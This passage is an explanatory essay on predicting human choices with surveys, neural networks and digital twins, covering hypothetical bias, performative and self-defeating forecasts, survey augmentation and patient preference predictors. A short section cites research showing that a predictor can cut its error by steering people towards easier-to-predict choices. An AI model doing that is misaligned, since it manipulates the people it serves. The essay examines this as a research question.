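where S is 1 if the payment is hypothetical and 0 if it is real, and D is 1 if the food has the label and 0 if it does not. The real effect of the label is τ, the bias without the label is δ, and the bias in the effect is β. In the table, δ is zero and β is $1. Most experiments on hypothetical bias vary only the stakes, so they can't estimate β. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that varied both the stakes and a treatment, and found that the bias in the average was often a poor guide to the bias in the effect. In some cases, one was positive and the other negative.

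This limits what researchers can conclude from the experiments they use to test language models. The 70 survey experiments whose results GPT-4 predicted measured differences in what people said. The message that persuades the most people to say they will get vaccinated may not be the one that brings the most people to a clinic. That depends on β, which a survey experiment can't measure.

### How a biased answer can still predict a choice

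Answers that are wrong in a consistent way still contain information. If a bathroom scale always reads 3 kg too high, its owner can subtract 3 kg. *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations* (Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea by using hypothetical answers as evidence to predict behaviour, instead of treating them as the predictions.

They tested the method at Stanford University on the demand for 189 snacks. Hungry participants came to the laboratory in mid-afternoon and agreed to wait there for half an hour without other food. One group decided whether to buy each snack at $0.25 and at $0.75, knowing that one of their 378 decisions, picked at random, would count. Other groups answered hypothetical questions about the same snacks. Most groups had about 30 people. Raising the chance that a decision would count from 1 in 378 to 1 in 5 did not significantly change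 how often people bought.

On average, 24% of people bought a snack when the choice was real, and 31% said they would buy it when the choice was hypothetical. People also exaggerated the importance of price. Raising it from $0.25 to $0.75 lowered real purchases by 7.5 percentage points and hypothetical purchases by 15.9 points. Still, the snacks that more people said they would buy were usually the ones that more people bought. Across all combinations of snack and price, the correlation between stated and real purchases was 0.75.

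Bernheim and colleagues then imitated the data a real shop would have. For each snack, they kept the real purchases at only one of the two prices, and they were more likely to keep the higher price for snacks that people had said they valued more. In this data, the higher price appeared to lower purchases by only 2.5 points, because the snacks at that price were more popular to begin with.

Their correction has two steps. They first fit a line to the purchases that they kept:

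share who buy = a + b × share who say they would buy

They then use the line to predict purchases of every snack at both prices and subtract one prediction from the other. The constant a cancels out, so the predicted effect of the price is b times the change in stated purchases. Their estimate was −7.9 points, very close to the true −7.5. Stated purchases changed by −15.9 points, so b must have been about 0.5, which means real purchases changed about half as much as stated ones.

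The averages allow a rough check. If b is 0.5, a must be about 8.5 points for the line to pass through the average stated and real shares (31% and 24%). The published figures imply that about 39% of people said they would buy a snack at the lower price and 23% at the higher one. From these, the line predicts that 28% and 20% would actually buy one, which matches the real purchase rates.

### Better questions or a better correction

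Other researchers have tried to remove the bias by changing the question. Bernheim and colleagues tested several such questions on separate groups. For each question, the table gives two estimates of the higher price's effect, one that takes the answers at face value and one that uses them as predictors. The real effect was −7.5 percentage points.

| What people were asked | At face value | As a predictor | Correlation with real purchases |
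|---|---|---|---|
| Whether they would buy the snack | −15.9 | −7.9 | 0.75 |
| The same, with an appeal to take the question seriously | −18.8 | −8.3 | 0.69 |
| How likely they were to buy it | −12.9 | −6.3 | 0.64 |
| How likely others of the same gender were to buy it | −9.1 | −4.7 | 0.64 |
| The most they would pay for it | −26.6 | −9.1 | 0.60 |

Appealing to people to take the question seriously made the estimate worse. Asking what other people would buy seemed to give a much better estimate, but the answers were less closely related to real purchases than answers to the plain question were. Some improvement would be expected because people don't have to protect their own image when predicting what someone else will buy. However, Bernheim and colleagues suspect that people simply answered more randomly, which would shrink the difference between answers at the two prices and bring it closer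 to the truth by accident. Without data on real purchases, a researcher could not have known that this question gave a better estimate.

The plain question was the least improved and the most informative. Adding the other questions and ratings of temptation, regret, health and social approval to the correction gave estimates between −7.1 and −8.1 points, so there was little room to improve the estimate of the average effect.

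The hypothetical answers predicted levels of purchases better than changes in purchases. The correlation of 0.75 mostly shows that the answers match which snacks are popular. The correlation between stated and real drops in purchases after a price rise was only 0.44. Some of this weakness is noise, since each group had only about 30 people. But hypothetical questions are often about the effect of a change, such as higher pay or a new tax, so the lower figure is more relevant to a network that is supposed to predict how people would respond.

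### Conditions for a stable correction

The method works only if the same line connects stated and real choices before and after the change. In the snack experiment, the lines for the two prices were statistically indistinguishable. But a label saying that a snack is good for the planet might make more people say they would buy it without making more of them buy it. The labelled snacks would then lie on a lower line, and a model fitted to unlabelled snacks would predict an increase in sales that would not happen. Bernheim and colleagues have since revised their method to allow for bias that varies with the treatment, under specified conditions.

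Predicting the effect of a change that nobody has tried is harder, because there are no real choices after the change from which to learn the line. To simulate this, the researchers hid all the purchases at one price. The plain question gave an estimate of −8.2 points when they kept only the purchases at the higher price, and −8.4 when they kept only those at the lower price. This success is encouraging for predicting choices in new situations. The data used to learn the line included no purchases at the hidden price, but they did include other snacks that were about equally attractive according to people's answers.

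The same test failed with the question about the most people would pay. The method estimated an effect of −14.7 points, almost twice the real one, when trained only on purchases at the lower price. For most snacks, more than half of the group said they would pay at least $0.25. For many snacks, far fewer said they would pay at least $0.75, and at these lower shares the relation between answers and purchases changed in a way that could not be learned from the lower-price data. A researcher can detect this problem without knowing any real purchases at the new price by checking whether the answers about the new situation fall within the range of the answers about the old one.

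Bernheim and colleagues expect their method to work best when researchers can describe a situation fully and respondents can imagine themselves deciding. Most people know what it is like to be hungry and want a biscuit, but a nurse who has always lived near her family may have little idea how she would feel about leaving. Her answer may depend on what she happens to picture when she is asked. Errors of this kind may not be as regular as errors about snacks.

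The respondents can be different people from those whose choices are being predicted. In a second test, Bernheim and colleagues studied a website on which visitors lend small sums to borrowers. Sponsors promise to match the loans to some borrowers, and the researchers wanted to know how much this speeds up lending. In ordinary records, matched borrowers received money much faster, by 2.55 on a roughly logarithmic scale, partly because sponsors and lenders liked the same borrowers. When the researchers assigned matches at random, the effect was 1.24. They also showed borrowers' profiles, with and without a match, to 833 online workers who were not the lenders. The workers guessed how fast each loan would attract money and how likely they and others would be to lend. After the correction, their answers gave estimates close to the experimental result.

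### Whether a network could beat a person's own prediction

A network trained only on what people say they would do cannot learn how much their behaviour differs from it. The correction for snacks worked because it also used real purchases. A network trained on both could learn a far more complicated relation than a straight line, and Bernheim and colleagues already use machine learning for the versions with many questions. Their result shows that a model can predict a group's choices better than the group's stated choices do, but not that it can predict one person's choice better than that person can, because the method only predicts what share of people will buy each snack.

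An invented example shows why a network would need to know more than people's answers to predict each person's choice. Suppose 100 nurses say whether they would accept an offer, and all of them later receive it. Of the 60 who said yes, 30 accept, and of the 40 who said no, 5 accept. The answers match the choices of 65 nurses, 30 who said yes and accepted and 35 who said no and refused. A network that has learned from earlier nurses gives a 50% chance of accepting to those who said yes and 12.5% to those who said no. It correctly forecasts 35 acceptances, whereas 60 nurses had said they would accept. But if it has to name one choice for each nurse, it is still right only 65 times, because it can't tell which of the 60 who said yes will accept.

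Now suppose the network is also given data on who owns a home. Among the 60 nurses who said yes, 3 of the 24 owners accept, as do 27 of the 36 renters. The network can predict that owners will refuse, whatever they said, and its predictions will be correct for 83 of the 100 nurses. Each nurse knew whether she owned a home, but she may not have known how often owners who expect to move change their minds when they have to sell. To predict people's choices better than they do themselves, a network has to find facts like this one, which show whose answers to distrust.

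Personal data do not always contain facts that help predict a person's choices. In the interview study by Park and colleagues, self-reports did not help language models predict what people did in games for real money. However, those models mostly worked from prompts. The researchers also did not ask participants to predict their own moves, so the study does not show whether participants would have done better than the models.

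Some information that helps predict choices may not be in anything people say. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, scanned people's brains while they looked at pictures of 100 snacks, without telling them that they would later choose between them. Afterwards, the participants chose between the snacks in 50 pairs and received one of their choices. For each person, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 48 pairs and used it to predict the person's choices in the other two, then repeated this with different pairs left out.

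The brain scans predicted choices reliably better than chance for just over half of the participants. The models for these people were right 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and their probabilities were fairly well calibrated. When the predicted probability of a choice rose by 10 percentage points, people made that choice about 8 points more often. Smith and colleagues did not test whether the scans added anything to what people could have reported about their own tastes, so asking them might have predicted their choices as well or better.

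To compare a network fairly with self-prediction, both would have to forecast the same real decision. Before the hospital made its offers, researchers could record forecasts from each nurse, the network, and a colleague who knows the nurse well, then compare them with what the nurse decided. The nurse should give a probability too. If she says yes because she thinks there is a 55% chance that she would move, scoring her answer as a confident prediction would make her seem to know herself less well than she does. In the invented example, treating each yes as 100% and each no as 0% gives the nurses a Brier score of 0.35, while the network given only their answers scores 0.19 (lower is better). The network does better there only because its probabilities reflect how uncertain the decisions are, and nurses who could state their own doubts accurately might match it.

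## What happens when people learn what is predicted of them

Suppose a hospital's neural network gives a nurse a 90% chance of accepting an offer. The hospital can test this forecast by keeping it from her and seeing what she does. If a manager shows it to her, she may refuse because she dislikes being taken for granted, or hold out for more money. The 90% figure may no longer apply, because it was a forecast for a nurse who had not seen it.

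*The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), distinguishes private predictions, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can affect events and so make themselves true or false. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives everyday examples. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers take that road and fill it. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded from this kind of feedback that statistics and economic theory could never forecast the economy.

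### Predictors with complete knowledge

Philosophers later asked whether the same problem limits predictions about one person, even for a predictor that knows everything about them. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no machine could completely predict its own future, even under classical physics, in which the present state of the world seems to fix every later one. The machine would need a full description of its present state, but storing that description changes the state, and so does each update to it. Popper concluded that even a classical world is not fully determined. Most philosophers draw the weaker conclusion that a determined world may still be unpredictable to any predictor within it.

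Once a nurse sees a network's prediction of her choice, the prediction becomes one of the causes of that choice, so a correct prediction has to account for its own effect on her. This problem doesn't arise if she never sees the prediction.

Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, shifted the argument from the machine to the person. *Man as a Mechanism* (MacKay, 1959) discussed how scientists can study the brain as they study the heart or the kidneys. His argument, published in *Mind* in 1960, did not depend on any gap in the brain's workings. In it, a scientist knows the complete state of a man's brain and calculates that the man will choose porridge over prunes for breakfast. If the man comes to believe this, his brain changes, because having a belief is a state of the brain, and the calculation was about a brain without that belief. The scientist could look instead for a description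 that would become accurate if the man believed it. But that description would be inaccurate if he did not believe it, so the man would not be mistaken to reject it.

MacKay concluded that people are never unconditionally obliged to believe a forecast of their own choice. An onlooker who keeps quiet about the scientist's forecast would be wrong to reject it, but the person making the choice would not be. Sneezes and blinks are different because they happen whatever the person believes about them.

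The argument works best for a complete description of the brain, because any new belief would change the brain. A forecast that gives only the man's choice can be correct whether or not he believes it. If he can't stand prunes, he will choose porridge in both cases, and he would be wrong to reject the forecast.

### A person determined to prove the forecast wrong

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considered a person he calls a contrapredictive, for whom no forecast could be correct. She cares more about falsifying the prediction than about which option she gets. She knows everything the predictor knows about her, and she has time to work out what that information implies before she chooses. If it implied that she would accept a job, she would discover this and refuse. So the information implies either a false prediction or no prediction.

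A person who can calculate the prediction herself can act against it without being told what it is. Scriven therefore thought this was a stronger obstacle to prediction than ordinary self-defeating forecasts, which a forecaster can protect by keeping them secret. As he put it, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." Reversing the first answer doesn't help the predictor, because she can reproduce the reversal and act against the final answer.

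*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) points out that this proof tacitly assumes both the predictor and the chooser can finish their calculations. A predictor that doesn't finish may have failed only because it was too slow, and a chooser who doesn't finish can't know which prediction to defeat. But how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does.

In the simplest case, each side finishes only if it can do more steps of calculation than the other, so they can't both finish. A predictor that can do 1,000 steps will correctly predict a chooser who can do 900, but a chooser who can do 1,100 will defeat it. Scriven needed a chooser whom no possible predictor could predict. Even if every predictor has some chooser who defeats it, there may also be a predictor that succeeds for every chooser. Giving the chooser unlimited time doesn't solve this problem,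 because a predictor could have unlimited time too. Unless both could then finish, neither would ever stop calculating.

Lewis and Richardson's reply defends the idea that every choice is predictable in principle, but a person could still defy a particular network's prediction. A trained language model does a limited amount of calculation for each answer, so someone with a copy of the model and the same prompt could run it and do the opposite of what it predicts. Ye and colleagues have released Chiron, for example, so a person who knew which of her answers someone had given it could reproduce its prediction. Most people lack the prompt or the motive to do this. If someone tells a person the prediction, she has nothing to calculate, so the reply doesn't apply.

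### Announcements that remain correct

Even a forecast that people react to can be correct if the forecaster allows for their reaction. Grunberg and Modigliani showed this for prices in 1954, and Herbert Simon showed it for elections in the same year. Let q be the chance of accepting that the hospital announces to a nurse, and f(q) the chance that she accepts after hearing it. The announcement is correct if

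f(q) = q

Such a q always exists if f is continuous, meaning it has no jumps. The difference f(q) − q can't be negative when q is 0 and can't be positive when q is 1, so without a jump it must equal zero for some q.

Suppose the nurse becomes less willing to accept the more confidently the hospital predicts that she will, so that f(q) = 0.9 − 0.8q.

| Announced chance of accepting | Actual chance after the announcement |
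|---|---|
| 90% | 18% |
| 70% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 66% |
| 10% | 82% |

The only correct announcement is 50%. If the hospital announced it to many nurses who reacted in this way, half would accept, so the forecast would be perfectly calibrated. But no nurse could learn from it which option she was more likely to choose. If 85% of such nurses accept when they hear no forecast, a secret forecast of 85% has an expected Brier score of 0.13, while the correct public forecast has one of 0.25. The public forecast scores worse because announcing it makes the nurses' choices harder to predict.

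Now suppose a nurse always does the less predicted thing, and refuses if the forecast is exactly 50%. Her chance of accepting is 100% for any announcement below 50% and zero for any other. The function f jumps from 1 to 0 without equalling q, so no announcement is correct. An announcement of 50% would be correct only if she responded by tossing a coin.

A forecast for a group can be correct even if every member behaves this abruptly. Suppose each nurse refuses once the announced acceptance rate exceeds her own limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If the forecast is 30%, the 30% of nurses with lower limits refuse and 70% accept. A forecast of 50% is correct because exactly half refuse and the other half accept.

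Scriven objected that a whole electorate's response can also jump, because the predicted winner changes at 50%. Suppose 52% of voters support a candidate, but 5% of all voters are supporters who will desert him if a forecast shows him winning. Any forecast above 50% then leads to a vote of 47%, and any other forecast leads to 52%, so no forecast is correct. If only 1% would desert him, a forecast of 51% would be correct.

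A correct public prediction may exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster has to know fully how the outcome depends on the prediction, including how far people will believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in an uncertain economy a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that most self-defeating predictions about society have at least one correct version.

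Learning f is especially hard for one person's choice, because the hospital can announce only one figure to the nurse before she decides. The hospital could announce different figures to randomly chosen groups of nurses, but that would show only the average reaction, and many of the nurses would get forecasts that the hospital did not believe.

### Retraining on people's reactions

Developers can look for a correct forecast by trial and error. They release a network, record how people behave once they have its predictions, and retrain it on the new data. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analysed this process. In their framework, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and Risk(θ, D) is the model's average error on data from D. A model is performatively stable if no other model would fit the data it produces better:

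θ_stable minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_stable)) over all θ

Each round of retraining chooses the parameters that best fit the data produced by the previous model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by a given amount. γ measures how sharply the error function curves around its minimum, and β measures how strongly the function's slope depends on the data. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

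The forecasts to the nurse are a simple case because the model has only one parameter, the announced chance q. If the model minimises squared error, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. With f(q) = 0.9 − 0.8q, ε is 0.8, and a hospital that starts by announcing 90% would next announce 18%, then about 76%, 30% and 66%. The distance from 50% shrinks by a fifth with each announcement.

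For the nurses whose limits are spread evenly, f(q) = 1 − q and ε is 1. An announcement of 50% would still be correct, but retraining that starts from 90% alternates between 90% and 10% forever. For the nurse who always makes the choice predicted to be less likely, no stable point exists. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which retraining produces the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0.

The theorem does not guarantee that retraining a neural network will work. It requires an error function with a single minimum and enough curvature everywhere, which a neural network usually lacks. A recent survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), stresses that retraining may not converge if any assumption is false. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that most earlier work on stability also assumed that small changes in predictions produce small changes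 in the data. The basic framework also assumes that people always react to the same model in the same way, but they may get used to its forecasts or stop believing them.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the framework to cases where outcomes are known only for some people. For instance, if a hospital makes offers only to nurses with a high predicted chance of accepting, it never learns whether the others would have accepted, so its retraining data can't show that its predictions about them were wrong.

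### Forecasts that push people towards an outcome

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a model's only stable point can be the one with the largest error, which can happen when people tend to follow forecasts. Suppose the nurse is more likely to accept when the hospital predicts that she will, so that f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q. Again the only correct announcement is 50%, and retraining converges to it.

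| Announced chance of accepting | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The correct announcement has the largest error. An announcement of 100% is false, but it makes her choice so much more predictable that the error falls. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish between reducing error by learning what people do and reducing it by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

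Which of these happens depends partly on how developers train the network. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study an AI system whose predictions influence the events it predicts. A stop-gradient makes training ignore the prediction's effect on the outcome. In the example, such training would move the forecast towards 50%, while training that took the effect into account would move it towards 0% or 100%, because the error is smallest there. A hospital that wanted the nurse to accept would have a separate reason to choose 100%.

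### Whether people can predict a choice while making it

Instead of resisting or following the forecast, the nurse could just believe it, as she might believe a weather report. Some philosophers think she can't rationally do this while she is still deciding.

*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a man who has come into some money and says that he will probably gamble it away. He agrees that saving it would be better, but insists that he is only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. His evidence may be excellent, but he seems to be evading a decision, because he treats his own conduct as something to speculate about when it is up to him.

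Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi went further and argued that people should not assign any probabilities to the options they are deciding between. One of their arguments is that bets cannot measure such probabilities. A person's probability for rain is often taken to be the highest price she would pay for a bet on it, as a share of the payout. If she would pay up to $70 for a bet that pays $100 if it rains, her probability is 70%. But if the nurse already prefers the job and is offered a bet that pays $100 if she takes it, she gains by buying the bet at any price below $100 and then taking the job. Her willingness to bet shows which option she prefers, but not how likely she thinks she is to choose it.

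In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) adds that if the price did measure her probability, she would have to be certain of taking the job. Refusing would no longer be a serious possibility for her, and she would have nothing left to decide. Levi claims only that probabilities for one's own options are useless for deciding, not that they are contradictory. Spohn similarly argues that to choose between two jobs, the nurse needs to know what each would lead to and how much she would like it, but not how likely she is to choose it.

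In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz questioned the argument about bets. If the nurse doubts that she will go through with the move, she may sensibly refuse to pay nearly $100 for the bet, because she could lose the money. Levi replied that the argument concerns only options fully under her control, where choosing to move guarantees that she moves.

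In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects the link between probabilities and bets altogether, because betting on an event can change whether it happens. He is nearly certain that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he might lie awake worrying. He also argues that people have good evidence about their own choices, including their past behaviour and any slight inclination they notice in themselves. In one example, someone is choosing between two universities when one raises its salary offer by $10,000. It seems natural for her to think that she is now more likely to go there, even though she has not decided. She also does not have to be certain that she will choose rationally.

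Part of the disagreement may be about words. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) compare someone making a decision to an airport arrivals board whose flaps are still turning. It showed one time before and will soon show another, but shows none for now. If a detective was 75% sure that the butler was guilty and is now considering new evidence, one could say that she is still 75% sure or that she has suspended that estimate. Liu and Price think the more interesting question is what makes deciding special. They answer that people know some of their own mental states by considering the matter itself, so a question about what they will do becomes a question about what to do.

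Hájek's examples strongly suggest that people can have some idea of what they will choose, but that doesn't mean the idea should settle the choice. If the nurse sees a 90% forecast and accepts the job only because the network predicted she would, she has used the forecast in place of a reason. She can't tell from the 90% alone whether moving would be good for her, so it would be more useful to learn why the network made the forecast. For example, if most nurses who sold a house to move later regretted it, that is evidence about the move itself.

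### Secret and disclosed forecasts

Most of these limits don't apply if the network's output never reaches the person. Popper's problem and the need to find a correct announcement arise only when the output affects the choice. MacKay granted that onlookers could accept forecasts that the chooser could reject, and Levi and Spohn objected only to probabilities that people assign to their own current options. Only Scriven's argument applies to a secret forecast, and then only if the person wants to prove the network wrong and can reproduce its calculation.

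People can infer a forecast from how others act on it, even if nobody announces it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent rejects a driver because of his bad record. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully. Similarly, if a hospital used a network to find nurses who would accept low pay, the salaries it offered would reveal something about its forecasts. People can also consult a network about themselves. Someone who asks her digital twin whether she would be willing to move learns the forecast before she decides, so it may change the choice it was meant to predict.

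The accuracy figures for digital twins come from people who had not seen their twins' answers, so the figures don't show how accurate a twin would be for someone who had. Some people would ignore the forecast, and it might remain just as accurate for them. Researchers could measure how seeing a forecast affects its accuracy by making forecasts for everyone, showing a randomly chosen half their forecasts before they decide, and comparing how often the forecasts are right in each half.

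## How reliable a model must be for what it is used for

How accurate a choice model must be to count as reliable depends on the consequences of a mistake and on what the user would do without the model. A hospital that uses a network to choose which nurses to send a leaflet wastes some postage when the network is wrong, but a doctor who uses one to judge whether an unconscious patient would want resuscitation may not be able to undo a mistake.

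### Replacing survey respondents

A health service could estimate how many of its nurses would agree to move for 20% more pay by having a neural network predict each nurse's answer instead of asking them. If the predicted share is 10 percentage points too high, predicting more answers won't reduce the error, whereas a survey's random error shrinks as the sample grows. When opinion is evenly divided, a random sample of 25 nurses is typically off by about 10 points, so thousands of the network's predictions would estimate the share about as accurately as 25 interviews.

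Giving the network a lot of information about each person does not remove this kind of error. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) reports substantial bias when digital twins, each prompted with a person's full profile, replaced people in two experiments on default options, one about organ donation and one about green energy.

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) recommends combining the predictions with a smaller survey. The method, called prediction-powered inference, uses real answers from a few people to correct predictions about many. For example, the network might predict that 70% of 20,000 nurses would say yes. The health service also asks a random sample of 400 other nurses. The network predicts that 72% of these 400 would say yes, but only 58% do. It has overestimated by 14 points, so the corrected estimate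 for the 20,000 is 56%.

This is two points lower than the survey's result of 58%. The network predicted that the 400 nurses would be slightly keener to move than the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to include too many keen nurses, and the correction allows for that. It also works if the network is badly biased, because the bias affects both groups and cancels out.

If the predictions are poor, however, the two-point difference may be mostly noise. A refined version of the method therefore gives it a weight, λ:

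estimate = Ȳ + λ(P̄ − p̄)

Here Ȳ is the average real answer in the survey, p̄ is the average prediction for the same people, and P̄ is the average prediction for the larger group. The estimate is 56% with a weight of 1 and 58% with a weight of 0, which leaves out the network's predictions.

With unlimited predictions, P̄ has no random error, and the variance of the estimate is the variance of Y − λŶ divided by n, where Y is a person's answer, Ŷ is the prediction and n is the number of people surveyed. The best λ is the slope of the line that best predicts answers from predictions. With that weight, the variance is

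(1 − ρ²) × Var(Y) / n

where ρ is the correlation across people. A survey can therefore reach its original precision with a share ρ² fewer respondents. The wrong weight can make matters worse. If the correlation is 0.20 and the predictions vary as much as the answers do, the best weight is 0.2, and a weight of 1 would increase the variance by 60%.

| Correlation across people | Respondents saved, at best |
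|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 4% |
| 0.32 | 10% |
| 0.56 | 31% |
| 0.70 | 49% |
| 0.90 | 81% |

In the 19 new studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers correlated at about 0.20 with those of the people they modeled, so the twins could have replaced at most one respondent in 25. The interview simulations of Park and colleagues reached 0.56 on personality traits. They could replace almost a third of respondents, but only if the researchers had already interviewed everyone in the larger group for two hours. If that group is only as large as the survey sample, variance falls by half as much.

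Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, one on social attitudes and one on health. For the larger group they used the American Community Survey, which records facts such as age and education for far more people but doesn't include these questions. Conventional models trained on other people's answers made the estimated averages as precise as those from a survey with 7–12% more respondents, and language models helped less. The gains were generally larger for health than for opinions, and larger for averages than for estimates of how an answer depends on something like education.

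A gain of this size can be worthwhile, because an interview costs far more than a prediction. The same accuracy would be disappointing in a forecast about one person. Wei and Zhu give the example of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about children's earlier lives to predict how they were doing at age 15. The best model explained only about 23% of the variation in material hardship. Its predictions would be a weak basis for deciding which child needs help, but in a survey they would be as useful as 30% more respondents.

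### Why matching the average may save nothing

For experiments, the relevant correlation is within each condition. A twin has to predict who will respond more or less strongly than others who saw the same version. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* introduces the term "statistical substitutability" for when predictions can replace some of a study's human answers. The remaining answers, combined with the predictions, must give a valid estimate at least as precise as the full study would have given.

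The researchers applied this standard to twins in 12 experiments. The median correlation within conditions was 0.028. In ten of the experiments the correlation was below 0.10, so the twins could not have reduced the number of participants needed by even 1%. The largest correlation, 0.260, would have reduced it by at most 6.7%. Predicting the average effect accurately was neither necessary nor sufficient for this reduction. The largest correlation came from an experiment in which the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong, and the correlation was almost zero in the framing experiment, where they came close to the right effect size.

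Next they considered a study that had recruited only 90% of the people it planned to. For predictions to make up the missing tenth, the correlation ρ has to be above about 0.316 (ρ² > 0.1). They repeated the test 500 times for each experiment, leaving out different people each time, and the twins never made up the shortfall. In a much smaller study, with 128 people planned and answers from 114, the twins from the best experiment made up the shortfall in 17.8% of attempts.

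The results may have been weak because the questions were unrelated to the twins' personal data. The researchers therefore added a survey to which a person's party was directly relevant, in which Democrats and Republicans rated each other and guessed how the other party would rate them. The best of six language models, GPT-5.4, had an average correlation of 0.222 within the groups. Qwen3.8-27B came closer to the human averages but had a lower correlation. Even when the researchers calculated the weight from the complete human sample, no model reduced the variance by more than 6.9%.

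Real answers were much more useful for correcting the models' averages. Using 500 real answers, the researchers reduced GPT-4.1-mini's average error from 46.6 points to 3.5. But this correction is possible with any model that has a consistent bias, and it can't add information about individuals that the predictions lack.

### A use in which small gains may pay

A company choosing which advertisement to send can use a model whose estimates are inaccurate, as long as the model helps it choose better than it does now often enough to cover the cost. Market Business News reports on a September 2026 working paper about a bank that tried this with about 330,000 customers. The bank's existing models helped select whom to contact. For some customers, the bank then used digital twins, built from account and spending data, to help decide how to present an offer.

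Compared with the bank's usual messages, 6% more customers took up a credit card and 25% more moved their salary payments to the bank. These increases are relative, so if 2% of customers normally accept an offer, a 25% increase raises that to 2.5%, or 500 extra acceptances per 100,000 customers. A twin could be wrong about nearly everyone and still help produce a gain like this, and a customer who gets an unsuitable message can ignore it.

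The experiment doesn't show that the twins caused the gain, because customers in the new process also received a greater variety of messages. A third group, sent equally varied messages chosen by a simpler method, would have separated the two explanations. The bank may not care whether the twins or the variety made the difference, but a company deciding whether to pay for twins should, since it could vary its messages without them. The credit card result was also only marginally significant. The consultancy Oliver Wyman funded the research and employs its first 12 authors, who worked with researchers at Columbia Business School.

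### Deciding for patients who cannot speak

When a patient can't make or communicate a decision, doctors usually ask a relative or someone the patient has named. This representative is supposed to set aside their own preferences, and in many places must follow the standard of substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into the question of what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if they were able to, and the moral claim that that decision is the right one.

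*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review of 16 studies, measured how well representatives predict what patients would choose. Patients answered questions about hypothetical situations, such as whether they would want resuscitation if they were in a coma and unlikely to wake up, and their representatives independently predicted the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, 68% of the predictions were right. Representatives whom the patients had chosen did no better than those who were simply next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help.

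Random guesses between accepting and refusing a treatment would be right only half the time, though *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes representatives as no more reliable than chance. It is more revealing to compare representatives with a rule that ignores who the patient is. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, took such a rule from surveys of the American public. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and don't want it otherwise.

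In the situations where the researchers could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the representatives 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these situations were easier, with familiar conditions and treatments. So a rule with no personal information did as well as people who knew the patient, though the two may have been right about different patients.

Shalowitz and colleagues suggested adding facts about the patient to the rule. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal for a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted to survey large numbers of people about their background, health, values and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would use this data to estimate what a particular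 patient would want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a personalised version, a language model fine-tuned on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires.

### Tests of preference predictors

Nobody has yet fully tested the personalised version. The closest test used other machine-learning methods and covered only one treatment, resuscitation. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models trained on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing. One used demographic facts, another used information that medical records are likely to contain, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted whether participants would want resuscitation better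 than the participants' own partners did, with an accuracy of at most 70.6%.

That figure is close to the review's 68%, but the comparison with partners is more meaningful because the partners were predicting the same people's answers to the same question. Judging how much of the models' accuracy came from information about individuals also requires knowing how often the most common answer would have been right.

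Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4 on choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, it predicted another 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In a further test, its accuracy was 53% after five examples and 64% after ten, and more examples then added little. However, the researchers had generated the 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer, so the test does not show how well GPT-4 would predict a real patient's choices. Few patients who lose the ability to decide will also have left a record of 28 relevant choices.

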